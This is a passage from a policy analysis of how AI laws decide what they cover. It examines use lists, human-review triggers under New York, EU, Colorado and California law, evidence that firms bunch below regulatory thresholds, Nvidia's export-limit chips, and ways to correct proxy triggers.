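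The study shows where people got stuck but gives no overall error rate, and people who confidently misread a term would not have reported difficulty. Users turned most often to definitions and worked examples, and links to the text of the Act helped them least. The Commission's draft guidelines, published after the study, contain many worked examples.

### Harmful uses off the list, harmless ones on it

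The European Union's legislators acknowledge in a recital to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* that harmful bias can occur outside the high-risk class, for example in tools that score people's applications for public permits or licences. Annex III covers software that decides who receives public benefits but not these tools, even though a taxi driver who loses a licence because of a biased score may also lose a livelihood. The legislators responded by letting providers and users of such tools process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The new article states that it doesn't oblige anyone to do so.

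Annex III has other gaps of this kind. It lists pricing for life and health insurance but not car insurance, and credit scoring but not tenant screening by private landlords. It also has no entry for apps that create sexual images of people without their consent. The separate ban on those apps applies from 2 December 2026.

The European Commission must review Annex III every year and can add uses, remove them, or change the conditions of the exemption. An addition takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months. But the Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas, so covering a harm outside them requires new legislation.

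Some uses on the list look fairly harmless. Under the draft, a tool that ranks outside law firms for a company's legal work can be high-risk, because it counts as managing work relationships. The entry is meant to protect workers from discrimination that could damage their livelihoods, which is a much greater danger for a delivery driver than for a large law firm. In education, the list includes systems that evaluate what students have learned, even if they only use the result to choose the next exercise. A school's mathematics program that gives a pupil more fraction exercises after a few mistakes could therefore be high-risk. It probably couldn't use the exemption, since Modulos reads the draft as presuming that systems that track a learner's progress carry out profiling.

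The ban on exempting systems that profile people corrects the exemption imperfectly. It applies to the fractions program, which evaluates a pupil only in a trivial way, but not to the faulty CV parser, which can keep people from getting a job without evaluating anyone.

### The incentive to call a system preparatory

Exempting a system saves its provider a lot of money. The appliedAI Institute cites a 2021 estimate that a company with 50 employees would spend between €216,000 and €319,000 in the first year on compliance for one high-risk product. The median total funding raised by start-ups ranged from €1.4 million to €2.4 million across the institute's risk classes, so compliance for one product could take from about a tenth to more than a fifth of a typical start-up's funding.

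Nobody has to approve the provider's decision before the product goes on sale, and much depends on how the provider describes the product. A tool that writes a one-paragraph summary of each applicant could be a preparatory aid, but it could also be a disguised ranking if the summaries call some applicants "excellent" and others "adequate".

Authorities can examine an exempted system, order its provider to comply, and fine the provider if it misclassified the system to get around the rules. For a start-up, however, the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is 3% of yearly turnover. With sales of €2 million, that is €60,000, much less than the estimated cost of complying. The 2026 amendments extended this gentler treatment to somewhat larger companies. Having to withdraw the product, or losing customers who wanted proof of compliance, would hurt a start-up more than the fine.

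Registration makes misuse of the exemption easier to find, because an authority can search the database for every recruitment tool whose provider calls it preparatory. But the duty to register applies only to providers that accept that their system has a listed use. A company that describes its CV tool as a general writing assistant, and concludes that Annex III doesn't apply, creates no entry for an authority to find. Under the Commission's draft, that description wouldn't be accepted if the company advertised the tool to recruiters, but an authority would first have to find the advertising. Nobody yet knows how many providers will claim the exemption or decide that Annex III doesn't apply, because the duties for listed uses don't begin until December 2027.

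### One model, many uses

The best argument for a list of uses is that the same software can be harmless in one place and harmful in another. The appliedAI Institute found many examples. Software that analyses documents may be high-risk in a personnel department and low-risk in marketing. A method for predicting when machines will need repair may be low-risk in a factory but high-risk for wind turbines that supply the public grid. A compute threshold can't make these distinctions, because the model and its training are the same in both cases.

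The two kinds of trigger also cover different companies. The models that compute thresholds target use generative AI, but of the 111 start-ups in the institute's study that worked with generative AI, 14 (13%) were high-risk, about half the share among all the start-ups. Many of the other generative AI start-ups make tools for tasks such as marketing or customer support, where even a very capable model may do little damage.

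A list of uses works less well when the provider doesn't know how customers will use its product. This was one reason the institute couldn't classify 69 start-ups. One sold battery-monitoring software, which could be high-risk if it performed a safety function in critical infrastructure, but the public description didn't say where customers would install it.

Data Protection Report warns that a customer using a general-purpose chatbot can become a provider by accident. Suppose the owner of a small hotel pastes 200 CVs into a chatbot and asks for the ten best applicants. If the chatbot's developer has consistently excluded recruitment from its intended purpose, the owner has given the system a new, high-risk purpose. The hotel would then have the duties of a company that builds recruitment software, including risk management and technical documentation, even though it can't inspect how the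 system works. The applicants face much the same danger as they would from a commercial ranking tool, but the owner is unlikely to know that the law applies, and an authority is unlikely to find out.

A list of intended uses also fails to cover deliberate misuse. No provider writes in its instructions that a model is for designing pathogens or breaking into computer networks, so listing those uses in Annex III of the EU AI Act would cover almost nothing. The Act relies on its separate rules for general-purpose models to address these dangers, and the main trigger for those rules is training compute.

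## The human role in a decision as a trigger

Under the AI Act, a tool that scores job applicants stays high-risk even if a recruiter reviews every score. Several other laws cover software only when it makes or strongly shapes a decision about someone, so whether they apply to the tool depends on the recruiter's role.

The reasoning is that a person can catch the software's mistakes. But a person can take part in a decision without changing the outcome. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, software ranks them, and the employer interviews the top 50. If the employer adds a recruiter who approves the list every time, the same 50 people get interviews, but the law may no longer cover the software.

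### New York City's hiring law

The main test of this kind of trigger so far is New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in practice in July 2023. It covers software whose score, recommendation or similar output an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" when screening people for jobs or promotions. The employer must have an independent auditor check the tool every year for differences in how it treats people by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. An employer may keep using a tool that does badly in the audit, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

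Almost any ranking a recruiter looks at could "substantially assist" a decision. In 2023 the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, adopted a much narrower definition of the phrase. An employer meets it only if it relies on the output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, such as a person's judgement. The agency's 2022 draft also covered employers that used the output to "modify" such a conclusion, according to the National Law Review's *NYC Issues Proposed Rules for Its Automated Employment Decision Tools Law*, but the final rule dropped that word.

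The rule covers early stages of hiring. An employer that uses software only to choose whom to interview may need an audit, even if people make the final choice.

The weight test is much easier to get around. Suppose an employer gives half the weight to the job's basic requirements and half to the software's score. If all 1,000 applicants meet the requirements, the score alone determines their order. But the score doesn't have more weight than the other criterion, so the law appears not to cover the tool. Raising the score's weight to 51% would bring the tool under the law without changing who gets an interview.

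Outsiders can't see these weights. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that two employers could use identical software but have different duties, depending on how each describes its internal procedures.

### Exempt or breaking the law?

In the law's first months, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits and notices from 391 employers, much as a job seeker would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

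These figures are low, but they don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit might not use such software, or might have concluded, rightly or wrongly, that its recruiters have enough influence to keep the tool outside the law. It might also be unaware of the law, be waiting for an auditor, be withholding a finished audit, or have posted one where the students didn't look. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". The study's data would fit 20 of the 391 employers using covered tools, in which case 90% of them had published an audit, or 200 using them, in which case only 9% had.

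The employers' discretion also makes the published audits hard to interpret. Auditors report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. In the city's worked example, a tool selects 44% of Black applicants and 52% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.84. American employers try to stay above 0.8, because a lower ratio can prompt a discrimination investigation. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may really select groups at such similar rates, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them. An employer has good reason to keep a low ratio private, because a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fines, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year.

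In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025. The city agency had checked 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the agency.

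This gap is evidence of poor inspection, but it provides little evidence about the trigger. All 32 companies had already published audits, so they had presumably accepted that the law applied to them, and an employer that had wrongly exempted itself wouldn't have been among them. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the problems concerned matters such as the quality of the audits and the independence of the auditors.

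The agency told the state's auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It agreed to ask some employers to demonstrate their tools, which could show how much a recruiter contributes. But it declined to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to study why it gets so few complaints. Its attitude may have changed since. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a particular interest in algorithmic decisions.

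### Europe looks at what the lender does with a score

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. This trigger looks even easier to escape, because on a literal reading, one person signing off on the decision would be enough.

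The Court of Justice of the European Union made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the credit agency involved. The agency calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to lenders. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender appears to make the decision.

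The Court reasoned that treating the score as a mere preparatory act would create a risk of circumventing Article 22 and leave a gap in people's protection, according to a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. (The AI Act's later exemption for preparatory tasks shows that legislators don't always share this worry.) The important fact for the Court was that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", as Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* reports. How often a low score leads to refusal is a much better proxy than the presence of a bank employee, because it concerns what happens to the applicant.

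Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so the article applies even if nobody invokes it. There are exceptions, including for explicit consent.

It's still unclear how strongly a lender must draw on a score. The Court set no figure, and it took its account of lenders' behaviour from the German court that had referred the case, as Verfassungsblog (2023) observes. A high rate of agreement with the score doesn't show how much loan officers rely on it, because those who read every file carefully will usually agree with an accurate score, as will those who read nothing.

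The Court was worried about a gap that arose because one company produced the score and another used it. Its reasoning fits less well when an employer builds and runs its own ranking software, so a court would then have to decide directly whether the recruiter's involvement was real.

### Colorado and California go in opposite directions

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. Governor Polis signed the replacement on May 14, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. The new law applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by x.AI could delay it.

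Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers technology that companies use to "materially influence" important decisions in areas such as employment, housing and lending. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome. Software can meet this test by ranking or scoring people. The law excludes clerical uses and tools that organise information for a person without producing a score, ranking or other inference that influences the result. The attorney general may add examples and presumptions to clarify the test.

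Under Colorado's law, a company must offer human review to people who get a bad outcome, "to the extent commercially reasonable", but human review doesn't exempt a tool from the law. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the relevant primary evidence, and must not "default to the system output". The law doesn't require a bias audit. Enforcement may be limited, since only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

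California's privacy regulator chose a narrower trigger. Its rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved under the rules quoted in Faegre Drinker (2025), a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

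A recruiter who studies every list and then approves it unchanged can meet these conditions, but one who clicks "approve" without looking cannot. An article in the National Law Review tells businesses that sufficient human involvement keeps a tool outside the definition and spares them "burdensome compliance activities".

The regulator had started with a broader trigger and narrowed it in May 2025 after widespread criticism. Three months earlier, CalChamber (2025), the state's main business lobby, had argued that people's right to opt out should cover only significant decisions made without human involvement. CalChamber objected partly on legal grounds, because it thought the regulator was using a privacy statute to write general AI rules.

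### One résumé-ranking tool under four laws

Suppose the employer with 1,000 applicants buys its ranking software from another company, and all four laws apply to the employer's hiring. Whether they cover the software depends on what the recruiter does. The table uses New York's 2023 definition.

| What the recruiter does | Who gets an interview | New York City | GDPR, Article 22 | Colorado | California |
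|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The software's top 50 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Approves the list without reading it | The same 50 | Covered | Almost certainly covered | Covered | Covered |
| Studies the list and the résumés, could change the list, but always approves it | The same 50 | Depends on the weight given to the ranking | Probably covered | Covered | Not covered |
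| Weighs the ranking equally with two other criteria and replaces 20 of the 50 | 30 of the top 50 and 20 others | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered | Not covered |

The applicants fare the same in the first three rows. If the ranking unfairly puts older people near the bottom, they lose their chance of an interview in all three. California's rules don't cover the third case, and New York's may not either if the employer writes down the right weights. The European test does better because it depends on how closely the result follows the score.

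Colorado's law covers every row. The last row might be a false alarm, if the recruiter's changes remove whatever was wrong with the ranking. That error would put fairly little burden on the employer, whose main duties are to tell applicants about the software, explain bad outcomes and offer a review. It also may not be a false alarm, because the software still strongly influenced who got 30 of the interviews.

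### Do reviewers catch the mistakes?

A recruiter who never changes the software's list of candidates prevents none of its harm. It is harder to know how much a reviewer who is free to disagree will correct.

A hiring experiment suggests that people may follow biased AI advice even when they are free to reject it. In 2025 Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations with help from simulated AI. Without AI advice, or with advice that showed no racial preference, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the advice favoured one group, they chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time. Participants had information about the candidates and the authority to disagree with the AI, which is most of what California requires. They weren't filling real jobs, though, and a recruiter who has to work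 with the new employee might take more care.

Experienced staff did better in a study of real decisions. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied workers who used a risk score to help screen calls to a child welfare hotline. A technical fault had made the software show some wrong scores. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. So review can reduce harm when the reviewer has other evidence and the experience to use it.

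But overruling software more often isn't necessarily an improvement. Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. They reported in 2018 that managers who appeared to hire against the test's recommendations ended up, on average, with employees who left sooner. The study judged hires by how long they stayed, so it doesn't show whether those managers were more or less fair than the test.

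The last row of the table could therefore be the worst one for applicants. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 applicants deserve an interview and the software's list includes 40 of them. If the recruiter replaces 20 names at random, about 16 deserving people lose their interviews, and there is only about a 20% chance that any of the 10 the software missed gets one. The list would then contain about 24 deserving people, and the recruiter's involvement would have exempted the software under New York's and California's rules.

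## How often firms change course to stay outside a rule

Nobody has measured how often AI companies change a model, a product or a corporate structure to stay outside a law. Economists have measured similar behaviour in other fields, mostly by looking for bunching, which is an excess of firms just on the less regulated side of a legal threshold.

### Measuring bunching

A duty that begins at a fixed size makes a firm's costs jump when the firm reaches that size. Suppose a law costs a firm $200,000 a year if its revenue is $10 million or more, and firms keep 10% of their revenue as profit. A firm heading for $10.5 million can turn away slightly more than $500,000 in sales, losing about $50,000 in profit to save $200,000. Staying below the threshold is profitable for any firm whose revenue would otherwise have been between $10 million and about $12 million. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, calls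 this kind of jump a notch. A kink is a change in the rate at which costs rise, such as when a tax rate increases above a certain income.

To find out how many firms hold themselves back, researchers estimate how many would have been in each size band without the law, and subtract:

excess = observed − expected

They get the expected number by fitting a smooth curve to the bands that are too far from the line for the law to matter, and extending it across the gap. In this invented example, the number of firms would normally fall by 10 from one band to the next:

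| Revenue ($ million) | Observed firms | Expected firms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| 8–9 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 9–10 | 118 | 90 | +28 |
| 10–11 | 56 | 80 | −24 |
| 11–12 | 66 | 70 | −4 |
| 12–13 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 13–14 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The band just below the line has 28 more firms than expected, and the two bands above it have 28 fewer. Of the 150 firms with a reason to shrink, 28 (19%) appear to have done so. The other 122 stayed above the line even though it cost them money. They may not have known about the rule, or may have been unable to control their sales that closely.

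The result depends on the curve. *Ready, Set, Bunch!*, the World Bank's introduction to the method, explains that the method works only if firms move in one direction and not very far, and if, without the law, the number of firms would have changed smoothly with size. Researchers usually try several curves and gap widths to check whether the result changes much.

A cluster can also have causes other than avoidance. Dube, Manning and Naidu (2018), in *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers*, found that hourly wages cluster at round numbers even in administrative records. Legal thresholds also tend to be round numbers, so some clusters would exist without the law. Researchers can identify these with data from before the law took effect. Firms may also report a false size, which researchers can detect only with a second record of each firm's actual size.

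### French firms with 49 employees

French employers take on many extra duties at 50 employees, including a works council and a profit-sharing plan. *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses tax records covering all French firms to estimate what these duties cost. In most countries, the number of firms falls with size along a straight line on logarithmic scales. France has too many firms with about 46 to 49 employees and too few with 50 to about 59 to fit this pattern, and after that the line resumes at a lower level. Firms with exactly 49 employees were also more likely to have the same number the next year (12%) than firms with 47 (4%).

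Garicano and colleagues estimate from the drop in the line that the duties cost manufacturers the same as a 2.3% tax on labour, or about €14,000 a year for a firm with 59 workers. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of output if wages adjust only partly, and 1.3% if wages adjust fully. In *Size-based regulations and firm growth*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2017) add that some firms have their staff work longer hours or split into several legal entities. They also caution that the study doesn't measure the duties' benefits, so the duties may be worth their cost.

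However, firms themselves declare the employee counts in the tax records. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recounted the employees from payroll records, which are much harder to falsify, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that declared too few workers rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, which honest mistakes wouldn't produce.

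Employers face no penalty for a wrong headcount on the tax form, and that headcount is often the only one unions and employees can see. Askenazy and colleagues found that the share of firms with a works council, or trying to elect one, rose from about 25% to 60% when the declared number passed 49. An employer with 53 workers could apparently escape the duty to have a works council by declaring 49.

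That makes much of the French cluster a problem of enforcement. An employer with 53 workers and no works council is normally breaking the law, whereas one that stops hiring at 49 is lawfully staying outside the rule. Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting but doubted that it mattered much, partly because firms near the threshold also invested more per worker, as expected if they were really limiting their headcount. But dividing a firm's true investment by an understated headcount would also make investment per worker look higher. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu conclude in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (2022) that the threshold may have only limited effects on growth, and that the cost to the economy may be smaller than earlier studies found.

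### American companies near $75 million

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires public companies to have an outside auditor check their internal financial controls. From 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission repeatedly postponed this requirement for companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outsiders) below $75 million.

Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, studied whether companies stayed small to keep the exemption. They compared companies below the $75 million threshold with somewhat larger ones that already had to comply. The larger companies were a useful comparison because falling just below $75 million would not have exempted them. The study made the same comparison for 1999 to 2001, before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, to account for ordinary differences between the two groups.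 The exemption raised a small company's chance of being below the threshold a year later by about 8.5 percentage points, in a sample where 77% of companies were below it.

Some of the methods were expensive. Companies near the line invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. Other methods mostly involved timing. The rules measure public float on one day a year, and in the quarter before that day the exempt companies released more bad news and reported lower earnings.

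*Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* (Dharmapala, 2023) applied the subtraction method to the same threshold, using company filings from 1993 to 2015. After the Act, the smooth curve predicted 1,121 observations (each one company in one year) between $66 million and $75 million. The actual number was 151 higher, an excess of about 13%. There was no detectable cluster before 2003, which rules out a general tendency for companies to cluster just below $75 million.

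The cluster had almost vanished by 2010, the year Congress made the exemption from outside audits of controls permanent. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that companies still generally paid more for audits once they lost the exemption. Dharmapala thinks the small cluster casts doubt on claims that the rules are a heavy burden, but accepts that it could also be small because companies find it expensive to hold down their public float.

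The same ambiguity would affect any study of AI companies. How many firms avoid a rule depends on how hard it is to avoid as well as how burdensome it is to follow. A French employer only had to write a smaller number on a form to avoid the rule. Rewording a product description is nearly as easy, but a developer that gives up a larger training run could lose its place in the market. The rates from France and the United States therefore may not hold for AI laws.

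### Chips built to fit an export limit

The clearest case in AI concerns hardware. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of chips that had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a connection to other chips that could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second. The processing score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it handles.

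Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but a slower connection. It later did the same with its next and much faster chip, the H100, and called the modified version the H800.

| Chip | Processing score | Connection (GB per second) | Within the 2022 limit? | Within the 2023 limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
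| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | No | No |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Yes | No |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | No | No |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Yes | No |
| H20 | About 2,370 | 900 | Yes | Yes |

The slower connection at least slightly reduced the danger that worried the government, because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. But DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, so the chips could still be used to train a large model.

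In October 2023 the government dropped the condition about connections, which brought the A800 and H800 under the rule. It also limited processing power per unit of chip area, so that sellers couldn't avoid the rule by using more, smaller chips. One of the new thresholds was a score of 2,400, and Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored about 1% below it. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, warned chip makers that if they redesigned a chip to get around a threshold and help China with AI, she would control it "the very next day".

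The H20 is a more complicated case than the A800. It has less than a sixth of the H100's processing power, which makes it much worse for training, but its memory is faster, which matters a lot when a finished model is answering questions. The rule measured processing power but not memory speed, so Nvidia could keep the memory fast. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and told Nvidia three months later that it could resume them.

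By 2026 the argument was about licences rather than chip designs. In January the US government began considering applications to sell the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, case by case. Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, reported in July that very few had reached China. China also had to approve the imports, and it let in the first deliveries in August, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, then stopped shipping them without saying why.

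Nvidia's behaviour shows how quickly a company can redesign a product when a rule gives exact numbers and a lot of money is at stake, but it is a poor guide to how developers will respond to safety duties. An export limit can close a whole market, while a safety duty adds a cost to products the company may still sell. Even if full compliance cost a developer $2 million a year, that would be less than a thousandth of what Nvidia earned from licensed sales to China in one quarter. Nvidia could also make a weaker chip for one country and keep selling the original elsewhere. A developer that trains a smaller model to stay below a compute threshold usually has a weaker product to sell everywhere, unless it can make up the difference another way. Finally, the US government meant to leave a legal market for weaker chips, so sales of chips below the limit were partly what it intended.

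### Could bunching reveal avoidance of compute thresholds?

A researcher could look for more models than expected just below the European threshold of 10^25 operations. Suppose that without the AI Act, 10 models would fall between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations, and another 10 between 10^25 and 2 × 10^25. Now suppose the developers of three of the 10 models in the upper group cut their training runs from 1.4 × 10^25 operations to 9 × 10^24 to escape the duties, which is a high rate of avoidance.

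The lower group should now have about 13 models. But a count that averages 10 often comes out at 13 or 7 by chance, so under the usual 5% standard the researcher would need to see at least 16 before suspecting avoidance. Even with the three avoiders, the count would reach 16 only about 21% of the time.

This assumes the researcher knows each model's exact training compute. If the estimates are typically off by a factor of two, many models will land in the wrong group. The three avoiders would then raise the expected count in the lower group by only about 0.35, and the chance of seeing 16 or more would be about 6%, compared with 5% if no one avoided the rule. Garicano and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with their French data. They note that in their model, a typical error of 0.5 on a natural-log scale makes the cluster at 49 almost impossible to see. They estimated the error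 in their own data at only 0.12, whereas a factor of two is about 0.69 on that scale.

The researcher would need about 70 models in each group with exact figures, or about 5,000 with estimates this rough, to have an 80% chance of detecting avoidance by three in ten developers. Epoch AI's list has only 33 models above the European threshold, and most of their estimates are imprecise.

Official figures won't soon show how often developers change course to stay below the threshold. Developers notify the European Commission when they cross it, so the Commission gets good data on those above the threshold and very little on those below, where any avoiders would be. If it did collect figures from below the threshold, a cluster just under it could still mean that some developers had underreported, as in France, rather than changed course.

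The method also assumes that developers avoiding a threshold stop just below it. A developer that distils a larger model may end up far below the threshold, where the method would miss it. The expected curve is uncertain too, because the typical size of a training run changes from year to year and developers tend to release models in families of a few standard sizes. So the absence of a visible cluster below 10^25 or 10^26 is very weak evidence that developers aren't avoiding the thresholds.

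### Leaving the market

A company can also escape a rule by not selling its product where the rule applies. Bunching tests can't detect this, because the company or product disappears from the data. Sarbanes-Oxley may have led some companies to leave the public markets. Gao and colleagues' sample fell from 2,547 companies before the Act to 1,291 after it, which they attribute partly to such departures and partly to a drop in share prices.

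Several AI developers have kept products out of the European Union or delayed them there:

| Developer | Product | Reason given | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Bard chatbot, 2023 | Talks with privacy regulators | Arrived about four months after the first launch elsewhere |
| Apple | Apple Intelligence, 2024 | Duties to open its systems to competitors under the Digital Markets Act | Reached European iPhones in spring 2025 |
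| Meta | Llama models that process images, 2024 | "Unpredictable" regulation | Licences for Llama 3.2's vision models and for Llama 4 excluded developers based in the Union |
| Tencent | Several Hunyuan models | None in the licence | Licences excluded the Union, Britain and South Korea |

None of these companies blamed the AI Act's compute threshold. News reports at the time traced Meta's decision to doubts about whether privacy law allowed it to train models on Europeans' posts. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in Europe that July, although the model was well above the threshold. The Act's duties for such models did not take effect for another year, so the release is weak evidence of what Meta would have done if they had applied.

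Companies' explanations also deserve some suspicion, because a company lobbying against a law has a reason to blame it for a delay. Apple Intelligence initially worked only in American English, so many Europeans would have had to wait regardless of the law. Some withdrawals may also go unnoticed, since a start-up that decides to skip Europe doesn't need to announce it. The known cases are therefore not enough to determine how often companies withdraw or how often a law is the real cause.

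Withdrawing an AI product from a market protects people there from some harms but not others. Keeping a chatbot that gives bad medical advice out of Europe protects Europeans from that advice. But if a downloadable model could help someone make a pathogen, a licence that excludes Europe would not stop an attacker, who could download the model elsewhere or ignore the licence.

Withdrawal can also move the legal duties to another company. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the European market but a second company builds the model into a product and sells that product there, the second company counts as the model's provider. It then has to document a model it didn't train, possibly without the developer's help.

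## Ways to correct a proxy trigger

Lawmakers who want to keep a proxy but reduce its errors can add a second test, let companies or officials override the result, change the threshold as technology develops, or measure ability directly. Most of these corrections reduce either misses or false alarms, and several increase the other.

### Combining two triggers

A law with two triggers can require a model to meet both, or treat either as enough. Suppose two proxies each miss 20% of dangerous models and cover 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. If the law requires both, it misses 36% of dangerous models (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) and covers 1% of harmless ones (0.1 × 0.1). If either is enough, it misses 4% of dangerous models (0.2 × 0.2) and covers 19% of harmless ones (1 − 0.9 × 0.9).

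| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Precision, if 10 of 200 models are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One proxy alone | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Both, independent errors | 36% | 1% | 77% |
| Either, independent errors | 4% | 19% | 21% |
| Both, half the errors shared | 30% | 5% | 42% |
| Either, half the errors shared | 10% | 15% | 24% |

In the last two rows, each test misses half of the dangerous models that the other misses, and the tests share half of their false alarms. Combining correlated proxies helps less because the second test partly repeats the first. If the two tests' errors coincided completely, adding the second test would change nothing.

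Requiring both tests is more precise, but whether it makes a better law depends on the size of the harm. Under the earlier assumptions, compliance costs $2 million per model, each dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion in harm, and oversight prevents a tenth of that harm. Requiring both tests saves $64 million and costs about $17 million, while accepting either saves $96 million and costs about $91 million. If the harm is $10 billion instead, the savings are ten times as large and accepting either test is clearly better. The two rules are equally good when the harm is about $2.3 billion.

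California's SB 53 imposes its full duties only on developers that meet both a compute test and a revenue test. The table overstates the benefit of this combination because it assumes that each test helps to separate dangerous models from harmless ones, whereas revenue mostly shows which developers can afford to comply. Suppose a compute test covers 8 of the 10 dangerous models and 19 harmless ones, and 30% of the models in each group come from developers below the revenue threshold. Adding the revenue test reduces coverage to 5.6 dangerous models and 13.3 harmless ones on average. The miss rate rises from 20% to 44%, and precision stays at 30%.

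The real loss may be smaller, since a company that can pay for 10^26 operations often has large revenue or belongs to a group that does. If only 5% of the models above the compute threshold came from developers below the revenue threshold, the miss rate would rise to 24%. Nobody has published the actual share of such models.

A rule that applied to any company meeting either test would be strange here. It would cover a supermarket chain that trains a small model to forecast demand but miss a start-up that cheaply distils a strong model, because the start-up is below both thresholds.

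### Contesting the European presumption

Under the AI Act, a provider whose model crosses 10^25 operations can argue that the model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider can send "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with its notification. The Commission explains that the provider can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones or poses no systemic risk for another reason. This procedure reduces false alarms and leaves most of the work to the company, which knows the model best.

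The timing makes this way of contesting the trigger less useful. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training starts. If it argues its case then, it has to rely on forecasts about a model that doesn't exist yet. It must also comply with the duties until it hears that the Commission has accepted its arguments. Article 52 sets no deadline for that decision, so a provider could spend six months doing compliance work on a harmless model.

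Rebuttal can also create misses, because the Act compares a model with the most advanced ones rather than with a fixed level of danger. A company that released a model like GPT-5 today could point out that the model scores 8 points below GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index. But OpenAI treated the original GPT-5 as "High" for biological risk, and the release of more capable models doesn't reduce that risk.

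Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments on the draft of California's frontier AI report, suggest granting exemptions after deployment. A developer could apply once its model had been in use for months without materially contributing to a particular risk, or once people had stopped using it. The regulator would then have evidence from real use, which would be fairly good for common harms such as bad medical advice. But a few months without incident reveal little about the risk of a rare catastrophe.

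### Designating a model below the threshold

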